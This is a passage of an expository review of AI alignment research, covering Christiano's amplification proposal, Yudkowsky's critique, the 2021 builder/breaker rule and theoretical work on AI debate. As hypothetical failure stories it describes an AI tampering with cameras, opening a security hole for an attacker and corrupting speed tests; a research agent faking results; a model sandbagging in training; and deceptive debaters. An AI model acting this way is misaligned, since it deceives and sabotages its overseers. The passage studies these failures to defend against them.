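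Christiano also excluded any problem that would still arise if the AI were replaced by a secure human (someone nobody could manipulate), a very clever person or a large group. For example, an aligned AI might have to build a more advanced AI and fail to align it. A well-meaning person could fail in the same way, so he counted this as the next alignment problem, not a fault in his solution to the current one. He acknowledged that everyone "could still easily die" as a result.

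Dai found this boundary hard to locate. A system trained by reinforcement learning could learn to run almost any other kind of AI inside its own network, so competing with it seemed to mean competing with every possible AI. Christiano answered that he only had to match the optimisation the training algorithm does, not everything the trained system might later decide to do. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it means the approach could pass all of Christiano's tests and still leave people in serious danger.

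The third standard was cost. If an unaligned AI costs C, an aligned one that does the same work costs C + g(C). Christiano wanted g to be sublinear, meaning that g(C)/C falls towards zero as C grows. For example, if g(C) is the square root of C, alignment adds 10% to the cost of a 100-unit system but only 1% to the cost of a 10,000-unit system.

A constant overhead of 1 or 10 times C would make him pessimistic, and an argument that the overhead would be that large would qualify for the prize. If the overhead grew faster than C, he would consider the approach doomed. He would also have accepted an argument that the method stops working at some clear level of ability. These are his most useful standards because researchers could in principle measure whether a system meets them, but none of the winning entries was mainly about overhead.

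### Errors that grow from round to round

In iterated amplification, each model learns from answers that the previous model helped produce, so a small mistake in an early round could become a large one later. Several people in the prize thread made versions of this objection.

One commenter pictured a chain in which a model that isn't sure about a question passes it to the model before it, and so on down to a person. A model that passes down a question it could have answered only wastes time, but if it is confident and wrong, later models may learn from its answer. If each model has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake of this kind, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten rounds and about 63% over a hundred. For the risk to stay low however long training goes on, the chance of a mistake has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% and halves every round, the total chance of a mistake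 never exceeds 2%.

The commenter thought developers might be unable to arrange this, because each round widens the range of questions the system has to deal with. To train a model to recognise questions beyond its competence, developers need examples of such questions, but the ones that will come up ten rounds later don't exist yet.

Christiano replied that amplification works mainly by having the team break an unfamiliar question into simpler ones, not by passing questions to a weaker and more reliable model. After enough steps, the pieces should resemble questions the model has seen in training. He agreed that developers would need a guarantee about questions they couldn't sample, and that this was hard, but he thought it looked significantly easier than the whole alignment problem.

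He then narrowed down which mistakes mattered. A model may guess wrongly about what its users want, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible because of it. He was optimistic that a smarter overseer could recognise the really bad mistakes, and that a model could learn never to make them. But he said this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

A related objection came from one of Christiano's fellow judges on a separate prize for alignment research in general, whose results Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had announced in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. The judge argued that alignment depends heavily on what a system does in extreme situations, since having a very powerful AI is itself an extreme situation. Developers can't easily test those situations, so even the first round might lose alignment without anyone noticing. Christiano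 again answered that he was mostly concerned with whether the model stays corrigible. He thought corrigibility was probably a coherent idea and easy enough to learn, though he was far from certain. He was even less confident that his techniques could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations.

Another entrant granted Christiano nearly everything else he hoped for, including full protection from manipulation, and argued that the system would drift anyway. Voting among copies of a model can't remove a subtle misunderstanding that they all share. The entrant expected such misunderstandings because a model has access to a person's actions but not the memories behind them. For example, if the traveller rejects Bali because of a bad trip years ago, the model might infer that the traveller dislikes warm weather, and the next round would build on that mistake.

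Christiano had considered this loss of information out of scope because he saw it as a general problem with learning from people. The entrant disagreed because a person can ask questions to learn how someone else makes decisions, but a model that only imitates can't.

According to the entrant, the model learns to behave corrigibly without having the concept of corrigibility, and the reference point for each round is the slightly distorted version from the round before. The distortions add up like a random walk. In a simple random walk, 10,000 steps typically end about 100 steps from the start.

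The calculation assumes that nothing pulls the walker back. Christiano hoped something would, and a commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* thought much of the disagreement depended on this. If there is a "broad basin of corrigibility", a roughly corrigible model will help its overseers find its remaining faults, and each round will bring it closer to what they want. Without such a basin, distillation would probably erode corrigibility. The objection was serious but not decisive, because neither side had any measurements.

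### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky wrote his critique in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the proposal. He complained that no single version of it made everything work at once, and he also had several more specific objections.

One objection was that a system doesn't have good intentions just because its parts do. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent replies. Yudkowsky pictured amplification as a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" staffed by people who each live for one day. If the bureaucracy understands something that none of its staff understand, their good intentions can't guide what it does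 with that understanding.

Yudkowsky imagined a series of members who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He could see them inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, only by operating a machine that did the thinking for them. In that case, the goals that mattered would be the machine's rather than theirs.

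Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a group of aligned agents is aligned. He wrote that unalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures and "isn't a thing that magically happens". His plan was to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He thought experiments should settle whether people can divide up hard thinking in this way. He suggested finding simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results.

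In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one reader accused Christiano of deluding himself that he had removed the pressure towards misalignment. He answered that this was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have achieved it. Another reader doubted that anyone could safely divide a problem that would take a brilliant scientist a year. Christiano asked whether the reader really believed that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He could imagine them falling short on a few problems that need unusual creativity, but not on the reader's example of working out how to upload a human brain.

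Yudkowsky raised a further objection about what imitation can guarantee. Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, because the imitation would have that person's properties and no others. This was why he found Christiano's work exciting. But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming one. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate people exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and that a less exact imitation would lose the guarantee.

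Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the model's internal workings could tell when an action had a hidden purpose, and that other techniques could rule out disasters in unusual situations. He said he would be "largely convinced" that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

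Yudkowsky also estimated how much human work would be needed for a method Christiano had once suggested, in which developers train a million different predictors of human behaviour and discard those that real people prove wrong. If a bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to a harmful version of each of a billion of them, about 1,000 harmful messages would get through. The predictor only has to lower the probability of each genuine message by one part in a million to do this, so each comparison with a real person is very weak evidence against it. A million comparisons change the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and seven million change them by a factor of about 1,000. With a million predictors, some can gain an advantage by luck, so Yudkowsky estimated that developers would need 14 million comparisons. If each one takes a person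 a day, that is about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thought a better method would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, and he was already pessimistic about large groups of predictors for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable. Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme about 20 times slower than its rivals, but Christiano thought even 10 times slower was "almost totally doomed".

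Yudkowsky also argued from evolution, which optimised people for spreading their genes but left them with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes. He expected the same of any general intelligence that developers produce by similar methods. Christiano answered in the comments that nobody had been trying to prevent this during evolution, while developers could test a system in situations where its goals might differ from the intended ones. They could also train each system with the help of another system nearly as clever. Since they wanted corrigibility and not one precise goal, he compared their task to breeding animals for docility.

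Yudkowsky thought the scheme would work only for developers who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but thought other approaches to alignment would face them too. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, was most worried about whether a group could reach high ability at all, and about what happens when imitation is inexact.

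The claim about imitation is the easiest to compare with later events. In a discussion a few years afterwards, one participant wrote that researchers at MIRI had never expected simple questions about ethics to be the hard part. Another partly agreed, but argued that language models had made Yudkowsky's claim about imitation look much worse, because systems like GPT-3 suggested that inexact imitations of people could do useful work, and broadly share people's sense of what one ought to do, before they became powerful enough to be dangerous. The first participant replied that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how its more powerful successors will behave. Language models undermine the idea that useful imitation requires a superintelligence, but the participant who cited them acknowledged that they don't settle whether a large group of imitations would stay aligned.

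### The 2021 rule

In March 2021 Christiano described how he was by then judging his own proposals. He wanted a competitive training method that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He ruled out a method if anyone could tell a plausible story in which it produced such an AI or was uncompetitive.

Even a very unlikely story of failure counts as an objection if it contradicts nothing known. Christiano thought this high standard made the work easier in some ways. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than predicting how it will usually behave. Researchers can use simple, extreme examples and don't need to know what future AI systems will look like.

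He tests a failure story by adding detail. In the simple method he began with, people rate predicted videos of each plan's results, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows people a pleasing fiction. To do this, it might change some configuration files to create a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The fiction might get a better rating because the AI's job is to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's speed. Details like these can show that a story was incoherent, or that it depends on a fact about the world that researchers are willing to rule out by assumption.

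If a method survived, Christiano made it more precise, which gave him more to attack. If the more precise version also survived, he thought someone should build it. If every method failed, he looked for what the failures had in common, in case that explained why alignment is impossible in the worst case. He counted such an explanation as a second way for the project to succeed. It would resemble the arguments that the 2018 prize was meant to find, but he no longer needed such an argument before rejecting a particular method.

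### The low-level physics story

Christiano applied the rule to imitative generalization, the search for written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that help them predict the data.

In the failure story, an AI learns to predict videos by simulating the world atom by atom. It also learns an easy way to read the video data off the simulation, perhaps by finding the atoms that store bits in a computer's memory. It never learns anything explicit about how atoms relate to people, cameras or lies, because it can predict the videos without this.

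To match these predictions, people need all the same low-level facts in z. Suppose somebody adds a further statement, h, explaining which arrangements of atoms mean that an intruder has tampered with the camera. The first part of the score changes from log P<sub>H</sub>(z) to

log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + log P<sub>H</sub>(h | z).

The new term is negative unless people were already certain of h. The second part of the score, which measures how well people predict the data, stays the same because z already predicted the videos. If people gave h a chance of one in 1,000 beforehand, adding it lowers the score by about 10 bits. The search therefore leaves h out, and people end up with an accurate description of the atoms that doesn't tell them whether the video shows what really happened.

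When Christiano looked more closely, he found that the story contradicts itself, so by his own rule he had to reject it. No computer can completely simulate a situation that includes itself, because it would have to simulate its own simulation in full detail.

Christiano then rebuilt the failure story. The AI has to use rough, high-level reasoning about some parts of the world, but its concepts could still be more basic than people's, or simpler and alien. People would face the same gap between a description that predicts the data and the facts they care about. Christiano thought this version could probably happen, so he resumed looking for an improvement or a replacement.

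The rebuilt story is less specific than the original, which makes it harder to refute. A breaker could misuse the rule by switching to vaguer language whenever someone finds a contradiction. In this case the change seems fair, because the argument about the score doesn't depend on atoms. It requires only a set of concepts that predicts the data without including what people want to know. The story doesn't show whether a real network would learn such concepts.

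### How likely was success?

Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. This is not the probability that AI will turn out well, since a method that fails in some strange case might work well in practice, and a method with no plausible failure story still has to be built and used.

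He based the guess mostly on intuition. The problem had looked much harder to him ten years earlier. He had noticed that theoretical problems in mathematics and computer science often end with either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and improve with scale, so alignment might too. And he felt strongly that people who understood what they were doing should be able to avoid building a machine that deceives them. He admitted that it would be crazy to be confident on this basis. He also gave about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work would matter.

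### Objections to the rule

The most obvious objection is that the stories describe unrealistic AI systems. No neural network works by simulating atoms or deducing conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but expected powerful networks to take steps that resemble deduction, physical modelling and updating on evidence. He doubted that a method that failed on simple thinking would work on complicated thinking. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. He thought a method was more likely to work in simple cases and fail in complicated ones. If so, researchers would find the simple failures first and then move on.

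This reply gives a good reason to start with simple cases, but it doesn't show that a method should be abandoned because of a case that no real network resembles.

Shah objected that the rule might reject everything. His basic worry about AI is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how these behave in new circumstances, and he thought a breaker could always raise that worry. Christiano answered that a breaker's story has to end with something bad happening, so he would want to know what the model was thinking and why that led it to kill people.

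Shah then offered a template in which developers train a model without considering some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the neglected circumstance arises. This seemed to him consistent with everything people know. Christiano said he would start roughly there, then ask what about the rule and the circumstance causes a disaster, and whether training would produce that rule rather than a better one. He could add detail in any direction, but not forever, so at some point he had to accept that a story seemed plausible enough.

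Christiano and Shah largely agreed in the end. Christiano acknowledged that the method requires discretion, and Shah said he was less criticising the method than reporting that he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgements. This is still a limitation, because others have trouble checking the verdicts if only one person can reliably tell which stories count.

A reviewer who admired the 2021 description listed some of its judgement calls, including what makes a story plausible, an algorithm precise enough, or a proposal sufficiently doomed. The reviewer also wondered whether using AI assistants to evaluate an AI already assumes that the assistants are aligned. Christiano compared the situation to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into formal definitions. He accepted that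 the comparison is imperfect. Nobody can specify a story about the whole world as completely as a computer scientist can specify a difficult network, down to its last connection.

Some people thought researchers should spend their time on experiments instead of theory. Christiano wanted both done at once, and expected that practical work would eventually take far more effort than theory. Experiments might reveal failures nobody had imagined, and researchers would also need them to get numbers that theory can't provide, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as an unaligned one.

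The commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* who had complained about piling up speculative dangers gave an example of what experiments could add. In it, developers reward an AI for approaching diamonds. A breaker may say that the AI could learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and the builder may then design something very complicated to prevent this. The commenter suggested first finding out which of the two the AI would learn to care about. If early training attaches its motivation to the idea of a diamond, it may never come to care about the reward process, and a simple method might be good enough.

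Abram Demski, who wrote the post, saw less of a conflict. He described the exercise as a cooperative game in which both players map the possible plans, with the breaker guarding against accepting a bad plan and the builder against rejecting a good one. The builder may argue only that a plan will probably work. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, and a builder who thinks one is improbable has to state the assumptions that make it so. Demski compared the process to a search in which researchers look harder at promising options and can return to abandoned ones. He thought a helpful breaker should attack a plan's central idea, and that a fiddly technical objection is often a good sign for the plan, because it suggests the breaker found nothing worse.

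Demski's version answers part of the commenter's objection because it allows evidence about likelihood, which Christiano's version deliberately excludes. An experiment showing that a failure is rare would matter a great deal to Demski's builder, but it wouldn't make a method acceptable under the 2021 rule unless it also made the failure story implausible.

### What each verdict changed

The three main failure stories had different origins, and researchers responded to them in different ways.

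| Failure story | Origin | Verdict | Effect on the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Thought experiments from 2016 | Meta-execution can't solve it on its own | Discussion of security amplification faded |
| Inaccessible information | Thought experiments, set out in 2020 | Amplification and debate are probably not enough | Christiano turned to imitative generalization, then to eliciting latent knowledge |
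| Obfuscated arguments | Debates between people in 2019 and 2020 | Changing the rules of debate probably won't fix it | Barnes and her colleagues gave up the hope that debate could reach PSPACE or NEXP in practice |

Obfuscated arguments can most fairly be called a discovery, because the researchers came across the problem while trying to make debate work. But inaccessible information changed Christiano's own programme more. He used it as the failure story against amplification and debate in 2021, and his worked examples didn't include obfuscated arguments. When Filan interviewed him that December, Christiano had left OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team, and was working at ARC.

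That order of importance follows from the rule, under which a possible failure counts as much as an observed one. The rule suits someone searching for a method that works in the worst case. A developer choosing between imperfect methods also needs to know how often each failure occurs, and in 2021 nobody had a good estimate for any of the three.

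## Theoretical repairs to debate since 2021

To solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, theorists need debate rules that let an honest debater win without finding the flawed step, while using about as much computing power as the opponent. The rules can't simply reject every long argument. Debate would then be sound, because false claims would never win, but it wouldn't be complete, because an honest debater couldn't defend a true claim that needs a long argument.

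### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power beats a dishonest one with no limit. They called the result "doubly efficient" because the judge also has to do very little work.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a task as a set of written instructions that a model follows step by step. Some steps need human judgement, which the paper represents as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions might be to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results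 after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Somebody has to judge which flaws are clear. A model can predict what an expert would say about each study, but paying an expert to check every prediction would be too expensive.

The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step she took in following the instructions, including her predictions of human judgements.
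2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice has been honest, her record has no wrong step for Bob to point to. If she has lied, an honest Bob can find one, because he has the whole record and can check each step by following the same instructions himself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for any problem that a computer can solve in T steps with access to human judgement. The honest debater needs at most T log T steps, up to a constant factor. For a task of a million steps, that is about 20 million. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is. For example, human raters would look at only a few sentences of a legal contract drafted by a model, even if it ran to thousands of pages.

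People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the full version lets Alice state the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then generate a random number that neither controls and use it to pick the answer. Bob can challenge a probability instead of a step. The judge then asks the question several times to see whether Alice's figure is close. The researchers also checked their theorem for this version in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs.

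Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged their method's main limitation, which is that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check. In slides for a 2024 machine learning conference, they listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

### When the argument is too long to write out

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that answers questions using quick rules of thumb learned from its training data. A justification that people could check would be about as long as the data, so the model can answer easily but can't write the record that doubly-efficient debate requires.

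The post argues that any computation can be broken into human-checkable steps, because human judgement is also a computation and, on a standard assumption in computer science, any computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. But the human-checkable version can still be far too long. If it takes the square of the model's number of steps, a model that needs 100,000 steps would have to write out ten billion.

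Debaters could save work by expanding only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's argument uses 1,000 shortcuts, and each shortcut stands for 1,000 human-checkable steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps, but she could instead list the shortcuts, let Bob challenge one, and write out only that one, for a total of 2,000. But Bob now has to know which shortcut is wrong. If neither debater can tell, he has to expand all 1,000, and the saving disappears. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only because it gives up this saving.

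One possible repair was to let Bob show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the factoring example, Alice claims that none of many ranges contains a factor of a very large number. Bob could multiply two primes he chose and show the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know that a range containing one of those primes has no factors in it, Bob can prove it wrong. The post calls these planted problems "trapdoors".

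Bob has to be able to make problems that he secretly knows the answers to, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. This isn't always possible. Suppose the problem is to find a text that a cryptographic hash function maps to a fixed output. Making up such a problem along with its answer is as hard as solving it. But if Bob may choose the output, he can pick a text and hash it. One reader pointed out that Alice's copy could just say "I don't know". This would count against her only if the planted problem were as hard as the real one, and the researchers didn't know how to state that condition usefully.

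### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a different repair in June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the mistake in it. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability picks an answer, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches hers.
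2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, which makes the main claim come out true or false.
4. The judge compares this result with the probability Bob gave earlier. Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
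5. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When the claims are simple enough, a person judges the chosen one, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

For example, suppose Bob gives the main claim a 90% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Alice can say that 90% was too high and gain, on average, 0.3 times the stakes for that round. The stakes rise each round, so a debater who exposes a mistake late in the debate more than makes up for earlier losses.

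Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue, whereas in earlier versions of debate her opponent usually did. This change matters most when an argument is obfuscated.

Suppose Alice uses ten ranges in the factoring example, and exactly one of her ten subclaims is false. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which range to challenge, and would lose nine times out of ten.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob says that the main claim has no chance of being true. He also says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Every combination he allows contains a false subclaim, so the main claim is always false, as he said. His probabilities are therefore consistent, and Alice gains nothing.

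Alice then has to choose a range and say whether 90% is too low or too high. For simplicity, suppose the judge can search that range. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. If she says "too high", the gains and losses are reversed. Her average gain is zero either way, so Bob doesn't need to know where the factor is, as long as Alice doesn't know either.

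### Why Bob can keep up with Alice

Bob's probabilities were easy to find in this example because the debaters knew nothing about where the factor was. In other cases, Alice may have partial knowledge that she can use against him. For instance, she may have noticed that some kinds of subclaim are true more often than he says.

The proof deals with this by constructing Bob from Alice. Bob starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, on average over many questions, the construction uses her method to correct him. This repeats until none of her methods reveals an error larger than some small margin δ. With q subclaims in each round, this takes at most about 2<sup>q</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections. The finished Bob is a program that consults Alice a limited number of times, so he needs more computing power than she does,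 but only by a bounded factor.

The theorem also has to guarantee that an honest Alice can win, which requires an assumption about her argument. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any particular subclaim.

Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim. The theorem has two parts:

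- **Completeness:** If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> by being honest, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness:** Whatever Alice does, some Bob of limited size can hold her average score to at most a/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η. Here a is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be made smaller by making Bob larger.

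If Alice answers only 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her to about 80% of the score she would get by always being right. Developers could use her average score to check whether training had worked. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument never helps her get away with a lie.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found a mistake in this theorem's original proof, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. They became coauthors, and the July 2026 version of the paper uses the corrected definition given here.

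### A stable argument and an unstable one

The paper illustrates stability with an example. Suppose Alice correctly says that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, and eight did. The majority would disappear only if at least two of those eight were wrong. In the worst case, exactly two are wrong but nobody knows which. Each of the eight then has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the main claim is certain to come out wrong, so ρ is 4.

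If the debaters split the claim once, the stakes are 1/16 in the opening round, 1/4 in the round after the split, and 1 at the final judgement. Bob can agree with Alice, or he can deny the main claim and either tell the truth about the studies or cast doubt on them. To stay consistent in the last case, he has to say that two of the eight studies are wrong, which gives each a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one study and says 75% is too low, and the judge confirms it.

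| Bob's strategy | Opening reward | After the split | Final judgement | Alice's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Lies about the main claim only | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Lies about the main claim and the studies | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth.

Now suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which have to be right. Bob denies the conclusion and says that exactly one step is wrong, but he can't say which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice can choose any step and say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01 when the judge confirms the step. With the same stakes as before, she would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by denying the truth.

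If the proof contained one wrong step that nobody could find, an honest Bob would give the same probabilities, and the debate would look the same 99 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. Prover-estimator debate deals with it by rejecting the proof in both cases.

Developers could adjust the stakes to accept the good proof. With q subclaims, ρ never has to exceed q, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. But the reward for honesty then becomes very small. If the debaters split claims into twelve parts three times in succession, and Bob challenged subclaims at random under the older rules, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 1,728 debates. Up to a constant factor, developers need about 64 debates to get a useful training signal when ρ is 4, and about 1,728 when ρ is 12.

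### Whether this solves the problem

In the online discussion of the 2025 paper, Barnes praised the researchers for stating the problem formally and proving something meaningful about it. But she didn't think the result should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively. She also found the title a bit misleading and expected the researchers to change it, but they kept it in the 2026 revision.

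Another researcher asked why she wasn't more impressed. Perhaps she already understood that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, which many people hadn't realized. Or perhaps she thought the proof of Bob's existence was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. Ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated is enough for soundness. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, and she didn't think prover-estimator debate did this for her original examples. She seems to be right. The honest physics arguments from 2020 had dozens of parts, and the judge often had to be nearly certain of each, so they resemble the 100-step proof more than the twelve studies.

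Still, the theorem improves on a rule to ignore long arguments, because developers can accept a long argument if it is stable, without writing it out in full or deciding in advance which arguments are obfuscated. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by passing off an unstable argument as a stable one. This is an advance on the debates of 2020, but it covers only some of the arguments people hoped debate could handle.

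Barnes saw two other reasons for hope. One was that the problem might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she knew of likely exceptions, such as translation learned purely from examples.

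The other was that somebody might find rules that depend on what the debaters understand. For example, debaters who understand a primality test could find a mistake in its proof much more easily than they could find a factor. Rules that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some long, unstable arguments.

How much prover-estimator debate helps also depends on how many important questions have stable answers. The researchers expected stability in areas such as empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. In 2025 they argued that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, because the debaters can take a majority vote. But people may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. For mathematics, where a single mistake can ruin a proof, the researchers suggested that the debaters write proofs a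 computer can check and use prover-estimator debate for everything else.

One participant in the discussion proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge would decide, without seeing it, whether the proof used some other theorem. The debaters would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, because arguing about whether an alternative proof was valid wouldn't settle the question. That is closer to the judgement researchers use when they choose what to work on.

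### Whether anyone could train Bob

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to get one. Every correction in the proof uses the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has when the subclaims are too hard to solve. The researchers wrote that the construction "cannot be run". Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is about as good.

The limit on Bob's size can also be very large. It is proportional to 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about a billion when Alice splits each claim into ten parts. It also grows with 1/η<sup>2</sup>, and η has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. With ρ equal to 4 and three splits, that reward is 1/256, which adds a factor of at least 65,536. These figures are upper limits, and a trained Bob might need far less, but they give little reason to be confident that the two debaters could be the same size in practice.

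Bob also has to know whatever Alice knows. If Alice had secretly found the factor in the factoring example, she could choose the range that contains it, claim that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9 by exposing her own lie. The proof prevents this by letting Bob consult Alice. When a reader asked what stopped Alice from hiding a flaw from Bob, the researchers answered that the two have to be the same model or very similar, and that Bob could also have access to Alice's reasoning. If Alice were a much stronger model, they expect she would find arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

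The researchers recommended that experiments keep the main features of the theory without following every rule. Alice should propose an answer and defend it, and Bob should state how uncertain he is about each step. Developers should also update Bob several times for every update to Alice, because the theorem assumes he has already adapted to her strategy.

### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, shortly before the paper on prover-estimator debate appeared, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which works out what a safety case would need if developers relied on debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

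Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre that the company resets after every task. The developers must show that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means being correct, that the agent will stay correct while in use, and that a few mistakes won't cause a disaster.

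Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The developers can't check most of the agent's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an enormous computation, M, that would explore every argument and counterargument, with a human judge evaluating each one. Nobody could run M, but the developers would argue that its answers are almost always right. They would then need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers. If a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, this comparison fails, because M would find a flaw that the debaters would miss.

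Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore leaves a space for a mathematical proof that the chosen rules closely match M. They expected prover-estimator debate to supply this proof but still listed the problem as open. The first version of the proof turned out to contain a mistake. They also left the evidence for stability blank, because they didn't know how to show that small changes in probabilities wouldn't change M's answers. For questions without stable answers, they expected debate to return no answer, which would be safe but not useful.

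Even a perfect match with M would leave some dangers. If people consistently misjudge certain kinds of claim, M will make the same mistakes. One reader of the 2025 paper described how a dishonest Alice might use this against Bob by picking subclaims that people misjudge. Bob would then lose whether he contradicted the judge or his own earlier probabilities. The researchers agreed that this was a big issue, and Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

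They also pointed out that Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination had dealt with this trick, the one with "the iceberg", in the debates between people, but prover-estimator debate had no equivalent rule. The 2026 version includes a partial one. At the last step, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate has to supply the evidence, so she can't adapt it to the disputed subclaim.

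Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". Another large gap was that a model might deliberately avoid its best moves during training so that training wouldn't reinforce them. But the sketch shows that a theorem about debate could support one of the four main claims, though only for questions with stable answers and judges who make no systematic mistakes.

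*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment differ too much from those in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have tended instead to write them to justify systems that already exist. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment safety cases, because the sketch's main evidence concerns how developers train the agent and keep training it during use.

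### Newer proposals

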